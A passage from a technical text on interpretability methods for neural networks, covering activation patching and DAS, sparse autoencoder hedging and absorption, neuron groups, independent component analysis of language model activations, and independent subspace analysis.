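DAS also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most places inside the networks, including some where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. Ranking methods by effect size therefore favors those with this excess effect. The excess may not show up in accuracy, because once an intervention has changed the answer, a larger effect doesn't change the accuracy.

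By this standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful is inflated, since the direction reduced the gap by 140.7% while the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%. The direction may still carry the signal, but the extra 17 percentage points aren't evidence that it does.

The whole activation at one place is an imperfect reference too, because patching it may do nothing if another place holds a backup, even though the network uses the first place. To allow for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patch each region of the sentence together with one other region and measure how much the extra patch adds. Patching pairs would find the second unit in "a or b", but could still miss a unit with two backups.

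### What independent units would prevent

If the units were independent as a group, giving each one a value it normally takes would not create an impossible combination. Pairwise independence is not enough. In the earlier exclusive-or example, every pair is independent, but patching A alone turns the possible combination 000 into the impossible 100.

The subspace illusion would disappear if the patched direction were independent of everything orthogonal to it, because patching would then create only combinations that real inputs can produce. Independent neurons aren't enough if the researcher then searches for mixtures of them. In the two-coordinate example, the coordinates were independent, but the search created the problem by choosing the diagonal. A method that finds nearly independent subspaces without labels doesn't choose them by their effect on the output, though it must still find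 the right ones.

Independence would prevent only some kinds of self-repair. If all the units in a layer are independent and a cut removes one of them, no other unit contains a copy of the lost value, so later layers can't restore it. Testing enough inputs would therefore reveal any unit the network uses, as it did for "a or b" with independent coins. But on one input where both coins are 1, cutting either one still doesn't change the output. Rescaling the residual stream can also compensate for a missing unit without any information about its value.

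An independent unit can also have a larger effect than the whole activation. If one unit raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 2, patching both raises it by only 1. The effect of 3 is real, but reporting it alone would exaggerate how much the whole activation supports the answer. For a single output, a researcher still has to cut units together as well as separately, even when their values are independent.

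## Sparse autoencoders when features occur together

Researchers can learn new units instead of looking for better ones among a layer's neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activation with a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which seems well suited to a layer that stores more features than it has neurons. But some features often occur together in the SAE's training data, and this affects what each entry represents.

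### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on recorded activations, usually without changing the original network. Its encoder turns an activation a into one value per dictionary entry, and its decoder adds up the entries' directions, weighted by those values:

s = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = Ds + b

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises

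‖a − â‖² + λ Σ sᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the values sᵢ to zero. The columns of D usually have length 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values.

An SAE could have one entry for each arrow in the plane that stores fur, wheels and text. Each feature would then have its own value, which isn't possible with only the two neurons. Barez and colleagues explain that earlier research on sparse dictionaries gave reason to expect this to work in general, provided that activations are sums of a few directions from a larger set.

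The training objective does not require entries to be independent. Its average penalty depends only on how active each entry is by itself. Two entries that are each active on 10% of inputs, at the same strength, add the same average penalty whether they are always active together or never active together. Independent component analysis, by contrast, optimizes for independence directly.

### Why one entry mixes two features

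*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few dictionary entries mixes features that occur together. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions f₁ and f₂, and each has strength 1 when present. Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, in 20% of the cases where feature 1 is present. The dictionary has room for one entry.

Let the entry output the fixed vector f₁ + cf₂ whenever feature 1 is present. The squared error is c² if feature 1 is alone and (1 − c)² if both features are present, so the average error in these cases is

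0.8c² + 0.2(1 − c)².

A pure entry for feature 1 has c = 0 and an error of 0.20. The error is lowest at c = 0.2, where it is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Training therefore favours an entry that mixes in some of feature 2, even though the output of such an entry is never exactly right.

In a real SAE the entry's value also varies with the input. If the encoder and decoder share a direction and have no offsets, the best direction contains about 0.24 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. Chanin and colleagues measured a ratio of about a quarter in an SAE they trained on such data.

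If feature 2 can also occur alone, the offset b can supply its average amount in the cases where feature 1 is absent. The entry then needs to supply only the difference, so for a fixed output

c = P(feature 2 | feature 1) − P(feature 2 | no feature 1).

This simplified formula correctly predicts whether the component of feature 2 was positive, negative or absent in four experiments by Chanin and colleagues. Feature 1 was present in 25% of the samples.

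| Relation between the features | Feature 2 present, given feature 1 | Feature 2 present, without feature 1 | Predicted c | What the entry learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

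A stronger sparsity penalty prevented the mixing only for the positively correlated features. With those features, a mixed entry also becomes active when feature 2 occurs alone, and the penalty discourages this extra activity. In the hierarchical case, feature 2 never occurs alone and a negative component doesn't make the entry active more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage the mixing.

With two entries, the SAE learned both correlated pairs correctly, even with a weak penalty. Entries that each represent a single feature can then reconstruct every activation exactly, so mixing features no longer reduces the error.

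Hierarchical features cause a different problem, called absorption, when each has its own entry. If both features are present, two entries that each represent one feature have values of 1 and a total penalty of 2. A single entry pointing along f₁ + f₂ can reconstruct the same activation with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The SAE therefore learns to switch off the entry for feature 1 whenever feature 2 is present. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an entry for words starting with S stays inactive on "short" because a more specific entry for that word replaces it. An explanation that lists only active entries would then omit the first letter, even if the network used it.

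### Too few active entries

Even with an entry for every feature, an SAE can learn the wrong features if too few entries can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this with five orthogonal features, of which an average of two were present per input. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with five entries learned all the features when an average of two entries could be active per input. When the limit was 1.8, an SAE that started with the correct dictionary moved away from it during training, and the entries for the other four features each gained a component of the first.

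In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were present on average, but the SAE could use only five dictionary entries at a time. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers who choose between SAEs by comparing reconstruction errors at equal sparsity could therefore reject the correct one. Allowing too many active entries also made some entries mix features, but many remained correct.

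Nobody knows how many features are present in a real language model's activation. To estimate how many SAE entries should be active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the entries' directions overlap, since entries that mix features share components. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 entries were active, and probes on a few entries worked best near that number. Many publicly available SAEs have fewer than 100 active entries. The measure is better for ruling out numbers that are too low than for finding the best one.

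### Reading and cutting a mixed entry

Suppose a researcher uses an entry with direction f₁ + 0.2f₂ as a probe for feature 1. Its reading is 1 when feature 1 occurs alone and 1.2 when both features are present, so the reading depends partly on feature 2. If feature 2 occurs alone, the reading is 0.2 even though feature 1 is absent.

One small component of another feature may be harmless, but a real entry could contain many. If an entry contains 0.1 of each of 100 other features, and each is independently present on 10% of inputs, the entry's reading has a standard deviation of 0.3 even when feature 1 stays fixed.

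Removing the entry also affects feature 2. In the example with a fixed output, it subtracts f₁ + 0.2f₂ from the activation. When both features are present, this leaves 0.8f₂ instead of f₂. When only feature 1 is present, it leaves −0.2f₂, a negative amount of feature 2 that real inputs may never produce.

Now suppose the later layers ignore feature 1 but multiply the amount of feature 2 by 5. Cutting the entry lowers the output by 1 on every input with feature 1, so a researcher who had labelled the entry "feature 1" would conclude that the network used that feature. This conclusion would be wrong even for inputs without feature 2.

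People often steer a model's output by adding an entry to an activation, which causes similar problems when the entry is mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a mixed entry could push the model towards a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once, a combination that no single token represents.

### Hedging in language models

To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 entries to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with an unchanged copy for comparison, on the same text. If an old entry contains part of a feature that later gets its own entry, the old entry should lose that part. They therefore measured how far the old entries' directions moved within the space spanned by the new entries, and subtracted the movement within a space spanned by 64 random directions.

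In Gemma-2-2b, this measure was highest for narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 entries or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536 entries, the largest size tested. In one case that fits the theory well, a single entry was added and came to represent CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The old entry that lost the most in the new entry's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files.

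The measure is less conclusive. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so learned directions may overlap more than random ones even without hedging. Part of the decline with width could also occur because 64 new entries may affect only a small share of a large dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues propose a remedy based on the matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that, say, its first 128 entries can reconstruct activations by themselves, then its first 512, and so on. This reduces absorption, because the general entries are also trained to reconstruct activations without the later, more specific ones. But the small inner dictionaries hedge more. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general entry's encoder, whereas absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues adjusted how much each level counts in training to make the two effects cancel.

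This worked almost perfectly for three specific features that were equally common. When their frequencies differed, no single setting cancelled the effects for all three. In Gemma-2-2b, SAEs that gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one scored better on several benchmarks than ordinary SAEs or standard matryoshka SAEs. However, two scores that should both measure how well an SAE separates concepts were best at different settings, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why.

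### When a mixed entry is correct

A mixed entry is an error only if the network itself keeps the features separate. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may merge correlated features. An SAE that also merges them then describes the network correctly, even if it disagrees with a list of features in the data. For example, if the network always handles "fur" and "ears" as one quantity, the SAE should have a single entry for both.

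A wider dictionary isn't necessarily more accurate. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries has a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two entries. When one entry splits into several, they recommend testing whether the new entries have distinct causal roles.

Training the same SAE with different random seeds can also produce quite different dictionaries. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the entries stay the same, although common and semantically clear ones tend to be stable. An explanation that names a particular entry should therefore at least still hold after retraining with a different seed.

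### Comparison with plain linear probes

If SAEs separated features well, a probe should work better on their entries than on the original activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification datasets with Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the work with Llama-3.1-8B. They found little advantage in using SAE entries. According to Chanin and colleagues, probes on SAE entries did worse than plain linear probes on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, even with very few training examples.

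Some comparisons look better for SAEs because they use an SAE's highest values across all tokens of a text, which can capture information that a plain probe on only the last token misses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank in the 2025 tests when the plain probe could also learn which tokens to weight.

Newer SAEs have done little to change this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of SAE that outperformed the available alternatives on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but did only marginally better than them on the 113 datasets.

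Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one reason for the weak results. In a spam detection test in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), a probe on a dictionary of about 262,000 entries did worse than one on a dictionary of 16,384, although a wider dictionary should hedge less. The wider dictionary had fewer active entries, 259 compared with 408. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that Kantamneni and colleagues also found that performance had a small negative relationship with width, but a significant positive one with the number of active entries. These results fit mixing caused by too few active entries better than mixing caused by a narrow dictionary.

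The way researchers build SAE probes may also contribute. Following the 2025 method, Tyagi and Heimersheim select the 1,024 entries whose average values differ most between the two classes, then train a linear probe on them. This selection tends to leave out suppressors, which a plain probe can use.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features are known. The activations are built from 16,384 linear directions in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies between features. None of the five kinds of SAE tested recovered the features perfectly, and SAEs again performed poorly as probes. Their poor performance on real models therefore can't be due only to features that aren't linear directions. Matryoshka SAEs identified the features best, despite reconstructing the activations poorly.

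Plain probes need labelled examples of a known concept, so they can't replace SAEs for discovering concepts nobody thought to label. But a plain probe is usually the better starting point for an explanation that involves a specific concept, such as a hard roof in a photograph.

### Groups of neurons that fire together

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use the dependence between neurons to find units. They record the activations inside a language model's MLP as a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

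A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a group by giving a weight to every neuron. Y gives each group's strength of activation on each token, and its values can't be negative. The method alternates between improving Z and Y, and keeps only the largest weights in each group. A neuron can belong to several groups, unlike in the clustering of BERT's neurons. Researchers can also use Y to see which tokens a group is based on, which helps them label the group.

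Shafran and colleagues tested 100 groups per layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B by amplifying each group while the model continued the words "I think that". Another language model scored the continuations for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the group's concept. The groups steered the output better than SAE entries in every layer tested, and often matched or beat the difference between class means, which requires labelled examples. The groups also detected concepts about as well as public SAEs.

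The steering comparison may favour the groups. The public SAEs have thousands of entries, of which Shafran and colleagues tested a random 100. Some of these may represent narrow concepts that are hard to express in a continuation of "I think that". They also trained SAEs with as many entries as there were groups, but hedging should be severe in a dictionary that small. Barez and colleagues consider the method competitive only on small-scale tests so far.

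The factorisation probably hedges too, because it also minimises squared error with far fewer groups than the model has features. If two features activate different neurons but often occur together, one group may contain both sets of neurons.

Shafran and colleagues also examined how groups of neurons for related concepts overlap. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by the groups for all seven days of the week raised every day's score by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in one day's group raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. An explanation of why the model wrote "Thursday" may therefore need both the shared neurons, which raise the scores of all seven days, and the neurons found only in Thursday's group, which raise Thursday's score relative to the others.

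## Independent component analysis of language model activations

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older way to learn units and, unlike a sparse autoencoder, it optimizes for independence directly. The textbook example is a room with several speakers and several microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA recovers the separate voices without being given the weights. In a neural network, the neurons correspond to the microphones and the features to the voices.

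### From mixed signals to separate sources

ICA assumes that each activation is a linear mixture,

x = As,

where s lists the values of the unknown sources, and column j of the matrix A is the direction along which source j adds to the activation. We know only x, so we have to estimate both A and s from the data.

ICA first whitens the data. If the sources are uncorrelated and we scale them to variance 1, the whitened data differ from them only by a rotation, and possibly a reflection. ICA then looks for that rotation. Correlations cannot identify it because they are zero after every rotation, so ICA chooses the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian.

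Suppose two independent sources are each 0 on 90% of inputs, √10 on 5% and −√10 on 5%, which gives them a variance of 1. One measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, and large for a coordinate that is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it. For each source it is 0.1 × 100 − 3 = 7. Along an axis at an angle θ to the first source, it is

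7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which falls to 3.5 at 45°. The axes with the highest kurtosis are therefore those of the sources. Mixtures have lower values because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, as in the central limit theorem.

Non-Gaussianity is also exactly related to total correlation, which is the sum of the coordinates' entropies minus their joint entropy. Rotating the data doesn't change the joint entropy, so total correlation is lowest when the sum of the separate entropies is lowest. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any variable with variance 1, so making the coordinates less Gaussian, as measured by entropy, makes them less dependent. But even the best rotation may leave the total correlation well above zero.

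### When ICA can recover the sources

ICA recovers the sources, up to their order, sign and scale, if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and they do not outnumber the dimensions.

*Nonlinear independent component analysis* gives the reason for the condition on Gaussians.

The article considers uncorrelated Gaussian sources with variance 1. Every rotation of them has the same distribution, so the data can't be used to tell which rotation is right. *How Many Separable Sources?* warns that ICA will still divide such data into components, but that random fluctuations in the sample will determine the result. Sources that are only slightly non-Gaussian can cause the same problem at ordinary sample sizes.

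Superposition violates ICA's condition on the number of sources: the plane that stores fur, wheels and text holds three features, but ICA can return at most two components there. If the three features are independent and equally common, every direction in the plane has the same excess kurtosis, half that of a single feature. This is because the fourth powers of the cosines of the angles between any direction and the three arrows add up to 9/8. Kurtosis therefore gives no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another.

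Related concepts violate ICA's assumption that sources are independent. If fur and ears have a correlation of 0.8, ICA can return either one as a component but not both, because whitening forces components to be uncorrelated. At least one component must mix the two, even if the layer has more dimensions than concepts. Barez and colleagues doubt that classical ICA suits neural activations, both because concepts depend on one another and because they can outnumber the dimensions, though extensions of ICA exist for the second case.

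### ICA as a baseline

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) made the first comparison between ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using small models from the Pythia family. For each direction found by either method, a language model wrote a description based on texts where the direction was active, then used it to predict the direction's values on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. SAE directions generally scored higher than ICA directions, but the two were comparable in layer 4, and the SAE's advantage was minimal in the final layer.

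ICA converged slowly, so Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million activations from the residual stream. In a comment on the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one of the researchers estimated that the SAEs had received 10 to 50 times as much data. The researcher also questioned whether more data would help ICA, since it can't have more components than dimensions and so can't learn rare features. The patching experiments didn't include ICA.

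### Making ICA converge

Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that researchers underestimated ICA because standard software often fails on language model activations. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million residual-stream activations per layer. They also fitted it to the models' token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any context is added.

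They used FastICA, an algorithm that adjusts the rotation step by step. Their version measures non-Gaussianity by the average of log cosh, which grows much more slowly than the fourth power, so a few extreme values matter less. The average is 0.37 for a Gaussian coordinate with variance 1. In the example above, it is 0.25 for the sources and 0.30 for their mixture at 45°, so the sources again differ more from a Gaussian.

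Liu and Han made three changes to the usual procedure. They divided each activation by its length, because a few tokens have extremely long activations that can distort the whitening. FastICA normally runs until every component has almost stopped changing, but they accepted a layer if 95% of its components had done so, and marked the rest as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

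The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed before any halving.

| Activations | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation, which made the algorithm converge more often. The last two layers passed only because the standard was lower. Convergence also doesn't show that the components are correct. Nine layers met the strict rule with just 1,000 normalised activations in a 768-dimensional space, even though so few points can easily produce unusual directions by chance. Liu and Han don't report whether fitting a different sample of text gives the same components, which matters for an explanation that names one of them.

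### One direction to read and another to write

Each component has a reading direction, which turns an activation into the component's score, and a writing direction, which the component adds to the activation. The reading directions are the rows of a matrix R, and the writing directions are the columns of its inverse. When there are fewer components than dimensions, Liu and Han use the pseudoinverse, which can't restore the part of an activation that the components leave out.

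For example, suppose component 1 writes along (1, 0) and component 2 along (0.8, 0.6). The reading directions are then (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67). If both scores are 1, the activation is (1.8, 0.6). The first reading direction has to subtract the 0.8 that component 2 adds to the first neuron, so the first reading is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.

To remove component 1 alone, we subtract its writing direction, which leaves (0.8, 0.6). If we instead ablate its reading direction, as people often do with a probe's direction, we get (1.44, 1.08). This sets component 1's score to 0 but also raises component 2's score from 1 to 1.8. Someone who measured the effect of this cut on the output would attribute part of component 2's effect to component 1.

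Reading and writing directions are related in the same way as a probe's weights and its activation pattern. If the components are uncorrelated and have variance 1, multiplying a reading direction by the covariance matrix of the activations gives its writing direction. The writing directions in *ICA Lens* apply to normalised activations, so editing the network with them also requires restoring the activations' original length.

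### How much context a component needs

Liu and Han first checked that their components were non-Gaussian. Values along random directions were close to Gaussian, those along SAE directions had higher excess kurtosis, and those along ICA directions had the highest. ICA was bound to score high because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison also favours ICA because it uses ICA's reading directions but the SAEs' writing directions, and projecting onto writing directions doesn't cancel the other features.

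A component might be non-Gaussian only because it detects one rare word. To find out how much text a component needs, they took the examples on which it was most active and ran the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to eleven. They recorded the length of the shortest piece of text for which the component was again among the 15 strongest components, with the same sign, and averaged these lengths over the examples.

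Most components in early layers needed only the token itself or a few tokens. Later layers had more components that needed longer context, and those that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers. A GPT-2 component for the word "after" needed one token and had an excess kurtosis of 298, while one for repeated section headers needed 7.7 tokens on average and had an excess kurtosis of 23. Across the three models, the rank correlation between kurtosis and the amount of context ranged from −0.41 to −0.50.

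This correlation suggests that the search for non-Gaussian directions favours narrow, local patterns. Such patterns are easy to label because the examples show what activates the component. Explaining an answer that depends on a whole paragraph may require directions that are closer to Gaussian.

### Can people label the components?

Liu and Han randomly drew 50 converged components from each model. Expert annotators inspected the strongest examples and tested possible labels on new prompts. They found a label for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127, or 85%. About two thirds of the components responded mainly to particular words, letters or short phrases.

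A second expert then tested each of the 127 labels on prompts that should or shouldn't activate the component. A GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence about fighting before "dragon" in a video game, and ranked first at that token. On a similar sentence about leaving before dinner, it scored 0.2 and ranked 634th. The expert found full support for 121 labels and partial support for the other 6.

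These rates are encouraging, but the second expert knew the original labels and may have been inclined to confirm them. Liu and Han also didn't apply the same procedure to SAE entries or random directions, so we can't tell how much ICA contributed to the success. Some labels also changed considerably. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" became "scientific reference-title final period", a much narrower pattern that would support a different explanation.

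One example shows how to read the components on a single input, a short story that mentions a bank with counters and vaults, "then a bank of earth holding the river in place". At the second "bank", several of GPT-2's strongest components had financial labels. These labels made sense because the model processes text from left to right and hadn't yet reached "of earth". An explanation of a token's activation has to rely on what came before it.

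### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to identify a concept. For a class of news articles such as "World", it averages each unit's values over an article, selects the k units whose averages differ most between that class and the others, and trains a linear probe on them. Liu and Han used eight datasets and two layers per model. Because ICA scores can be negative, they split each component into a positive and a negative part, which could be selected separately.

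ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models. It consistently did better than principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses directions by how much the activations vary along them. PCA components are also uncorrelated, so this is evidence that ICA's rotation step helps. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also did better than matryoshka SAEs restricted to small dictionaries.

The comparison doesn't include a plain probe on the original activations, which did better than probes on SAE entries in earlier tests. With a full set of components, ICA only changes the coordinates of the normalised activations, so a linear probe on all the scores could do no better than one on the normalised activations, apart from any gain from splitting the signs. ICA's advantage is that it concentrates information about a concept in fewer units, which makes the probe easier to inspect.

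### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing a few units affects one concept without affecting others. The procedure trains a probe for every class, zeroes the N units most associated with the target class, and rebuilds the activation. It then compares the drop in performance of the target class's probe with the drop for the other probes. For example, if the "World" probe fails while the "Sports" probe still works, the units are specific to "World".

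ICA did better than public SAEs in all three models when the number of units removed was small or moderate. Removing a few ICA components had a large effect on the target probe and little on the others. When more units were removed, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. One reason is that GPT-2's ICA has at most 768 components, so removing many of them soon damages unrelated information, whereas an SAE has thousands of entries to choose from.

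Liu and Han cite a 2026 audit in which Chanin cautions that the results of this test can depend on its settings. The test measures effects on probes, not on the model's answer.

### Overlap with sparse autoencoders, and the cost of each

Liu and Han compared the two methods' directions by finding the SAE entry closest to each ICA component's writing direction. Among the 50 audited GPT-2 components, the cosine similarity with the closest entry ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of about 0.44. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of 30,000 others, so many ICA components have a related SAE entry, but some have none.

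When an SAE entry closely matched an ICA component, it was usually active on the text that most strongly activated the component, but in the worst matches it was inactive. SAE entries tended to respond to one token or a short span, while some ICA components stayed active over a longer passage. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "financial" was active at "bank" and again around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

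The main attraction of ICA is how little data and computing power it needs. Liu and Han report that each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, needed 4 to 16 billion tokens of training data, and that the whole collection used more than 20% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. ICA used far less data, at one million activations per layer. However, Gemma Scope contains hundreds of SAEs, so training just one would take far less computing power than the whole collection, and downloading one takes almost none. *ICA Lens* reports the number of iterations but not the running times needed for a direct comparison.

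ICA takes less compute than training an SAE, but it covers far fewer features. It can't give every feature its own component when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, and on some layers it converged only with fewer components. It therefore seems most useful for a first look at a new model or an unusual dataset, where no public SAE exists. If an explanation depends on a rare concept, the lack of a matching ICA component is very weak evidence that the network doesn't represent that concept.

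### How independent are the components?

Liu and Han measured how non-Gaussian their components were but did not report how much dependence remained between them. Their results show that many components are easy to label and useful for probing, but not that the components are independent or that independence makes them useful.

The normalisation even rules out complete independence in practice. Every normalised activation has length 1, so in a layer with a full set of components, knowing all the scores but one leaves at most two possible values for the last. The scores are therefore dependent as a group, although with hundreds of components this has little effect on any particular pair.

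Related meanings are probably a larger source of dependence. At the first "bank" in the story, the five strongest components in layer 6 of GPT-2 included one labelled "Financial" and another for currency signs. One example can't establish dependence, but two such components are likely to be active together more often than by chance.

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured this kind of dependence in 300-dimensional word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector regardless of context. They calculated

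E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²)

for pairs of ICA components with mean 0 and variance 1. If two components are independent, the value is 1. It is higher if they tend to be far from zero on the same words. In the earlier example with two sparse sources, it is 1 for the sources and 4.5 for the two mixtures at 45°, because a single active source makes both mixtures large.

The value was 1.93 for components about dishes and beer, 2.32 for components about DNA and acids, and 0.996 for a component about blood and one for common words such as "and" and "was". Words that belong to both topics, such as "ribose", contributed most to the high value for DNA and acids. In 69% of comparisons, a language model judged a component's top words to be more closely related to those of its most dependent partner than to those of a weakly dependent one. In 27%, it judged them less closely related.

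These results come from word embeddings, so the amounts may differ in a language model's layers. The components from *ICA Lens* are public, so the same calculation would be easy to run on them. It wouldn't detect every kind of dependence, but *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) lists both testing components and modelling the dependence between them among the main advances since 2000.

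Cutting a single ICA component may create the same unfamiliar combinations as cutting a neuron, but no one has measured whether it does. Oyama and colleagues also linked each component to those it depended on most, which produced groups such as "license", "windows" and "cpu". It may be better to cut a whole group like this than any one of its members.

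## Splitting activations into nearly independent subspaces

Independent subspace analysis allows ICA components within a group to depend on one another and requires independence only between groups. In *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2007) run ordinary ICA and then group the components that still depend on one another. In simulations with 18 or 20 mixed signals, their method recovered groups of two or three sources almost exactly from 20,000 samples.

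A language model's layer has many dimensions, and it may store even more features than dimensions. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, introduce neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) for such layers. NDM divides a layer into subspaces at right angles to one another, using only recorded activations and no labels.

### Features that exclude one another

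Some features can't occur together. If the previous token is "the", it isn't "Mary", and if two digits add up to 5, they don't add up to 6. A group of mutually exclusive features works like a variable that takes one value at a time.

Such features can share a few dimensions with little interference. Readings from the plane that stores fur, wheels and text were correct as long as only one of the three was present. Features that often occur together would interfere with one another in the same plane, so training should push their directions towards right angles. In the ideal case, at most one feature in a group is present at a time, features in different groups are independent, and each group has its own subspace orthogonal to the rest.

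This arrangement would help with patching. Suppose an SAE has one entry for "the previous token is John" and another for "the previous token is Mary". If a researcher patches only the Mary entry, the activation may indicate both names at once, which no real input would cause. Patching the whole subspace for the previous token replaces one name with the other.

Huang and Hahn tested the hypothesis on a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20. On each input, each group had a 75% chance of containing one active feature, with a random strength between 0 and 1, and a 25% chance of containing none. After training, the network reconstructed 94% of the variance. Features in the same group overlapped, but every feature in one group was orthogonal to every feature in the other. Each group occupied five dimensions.

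When each group was active only 25% of the time, the groups' directions were no longer fully orthogonal. The two groups were then active together on about 6% of inputs, compared with 56% before. They were statistically independent in both versions, so orthogonality also depended on how often features occurred together. In another test, with four groups and only 10 dimensions, the network superposed two of the groups, so no orthogonal partition could have separated them.

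The ideal case also leaves out features like fur and ears, which are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. Their frequent co-occurrence should push their directions apart, but a method that splits activations into independent units should keep them in the same unit.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides separate support for the hypothesis in a case where its conditions hold. It describes a transformer trained on tokens that each combined symbols from five independent alphabets, though nothing in the input revealed this. The model came to represent each of the five factors in its own subspace of about two dimensions, orthogonal to the others. This structure was absent before training. Ordinary text is unlikely to divide so neatly into independent factors.

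### How the method finds the subspaces

NDM relies on the fact that points on a few lines are closer together than points spread over an area. Suppose a third neuron, added to the fur, wheels and text plane, stores brightness independently of those features. If only one of fur, wheels and text is present at a time, with varying strength, the activations projected onto the original plane lie on three arrows. But if we project them onto one axis of that plane and the brightness neuron, they spread over an area.

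The difference in distance can be large. With 10,000 random points on a line of length 1, the nearest neighbour is 0.00005 away on average. With the same number of points in a square of side 1, it is about 0.005 away, or 100 times as far.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Multiply all activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing the distances between complete activations.
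2. Split the new coordinates into equal blocks. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn started with 24 blocks of 32 coordinates.
3. For each activation, find the nearest neighbour separately within every block. In the best version for GPT-2, the search covered about 410,000 recorded activations.
4. Adjust R to reduce these distances, while keeping it orthogonal.
5. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between every pair of blocks with the KSG estimator and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge the most dependent pairs above a threshold, then continue training until no pair exceeds it.

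On the toy network with two groups, NDM found two six-dimensional subspaces, each almost perfectly matched to one group. With 160 or 400 features, a few subspaces still mixed groups because the training of R got stuck. The merging step generally worked well. In one test, two pairs whose blocks came from the same group scored 0.49 and 0.55, while all other pairs scored below 0.03.

Because R is orthogonal, the directions for reading a subspace are also the directions for writing to it. Changing one subspace therefore doesn't change the readings of the others, whereas ablating an ICA reading direction can. But NDM can't separate independent sources whose writing directions are not at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in the ICA example.

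### Do shorter distances mean less dependence?

Huang and Hahn also justify NDM using total correlation. As in ICA, a rotation can lower total correlation only by lowering the entropies of the individual subspaces. Shorter distances between neighbours indicate lower entropy within the subspaces, so reducing these distances should lower the total correlation.

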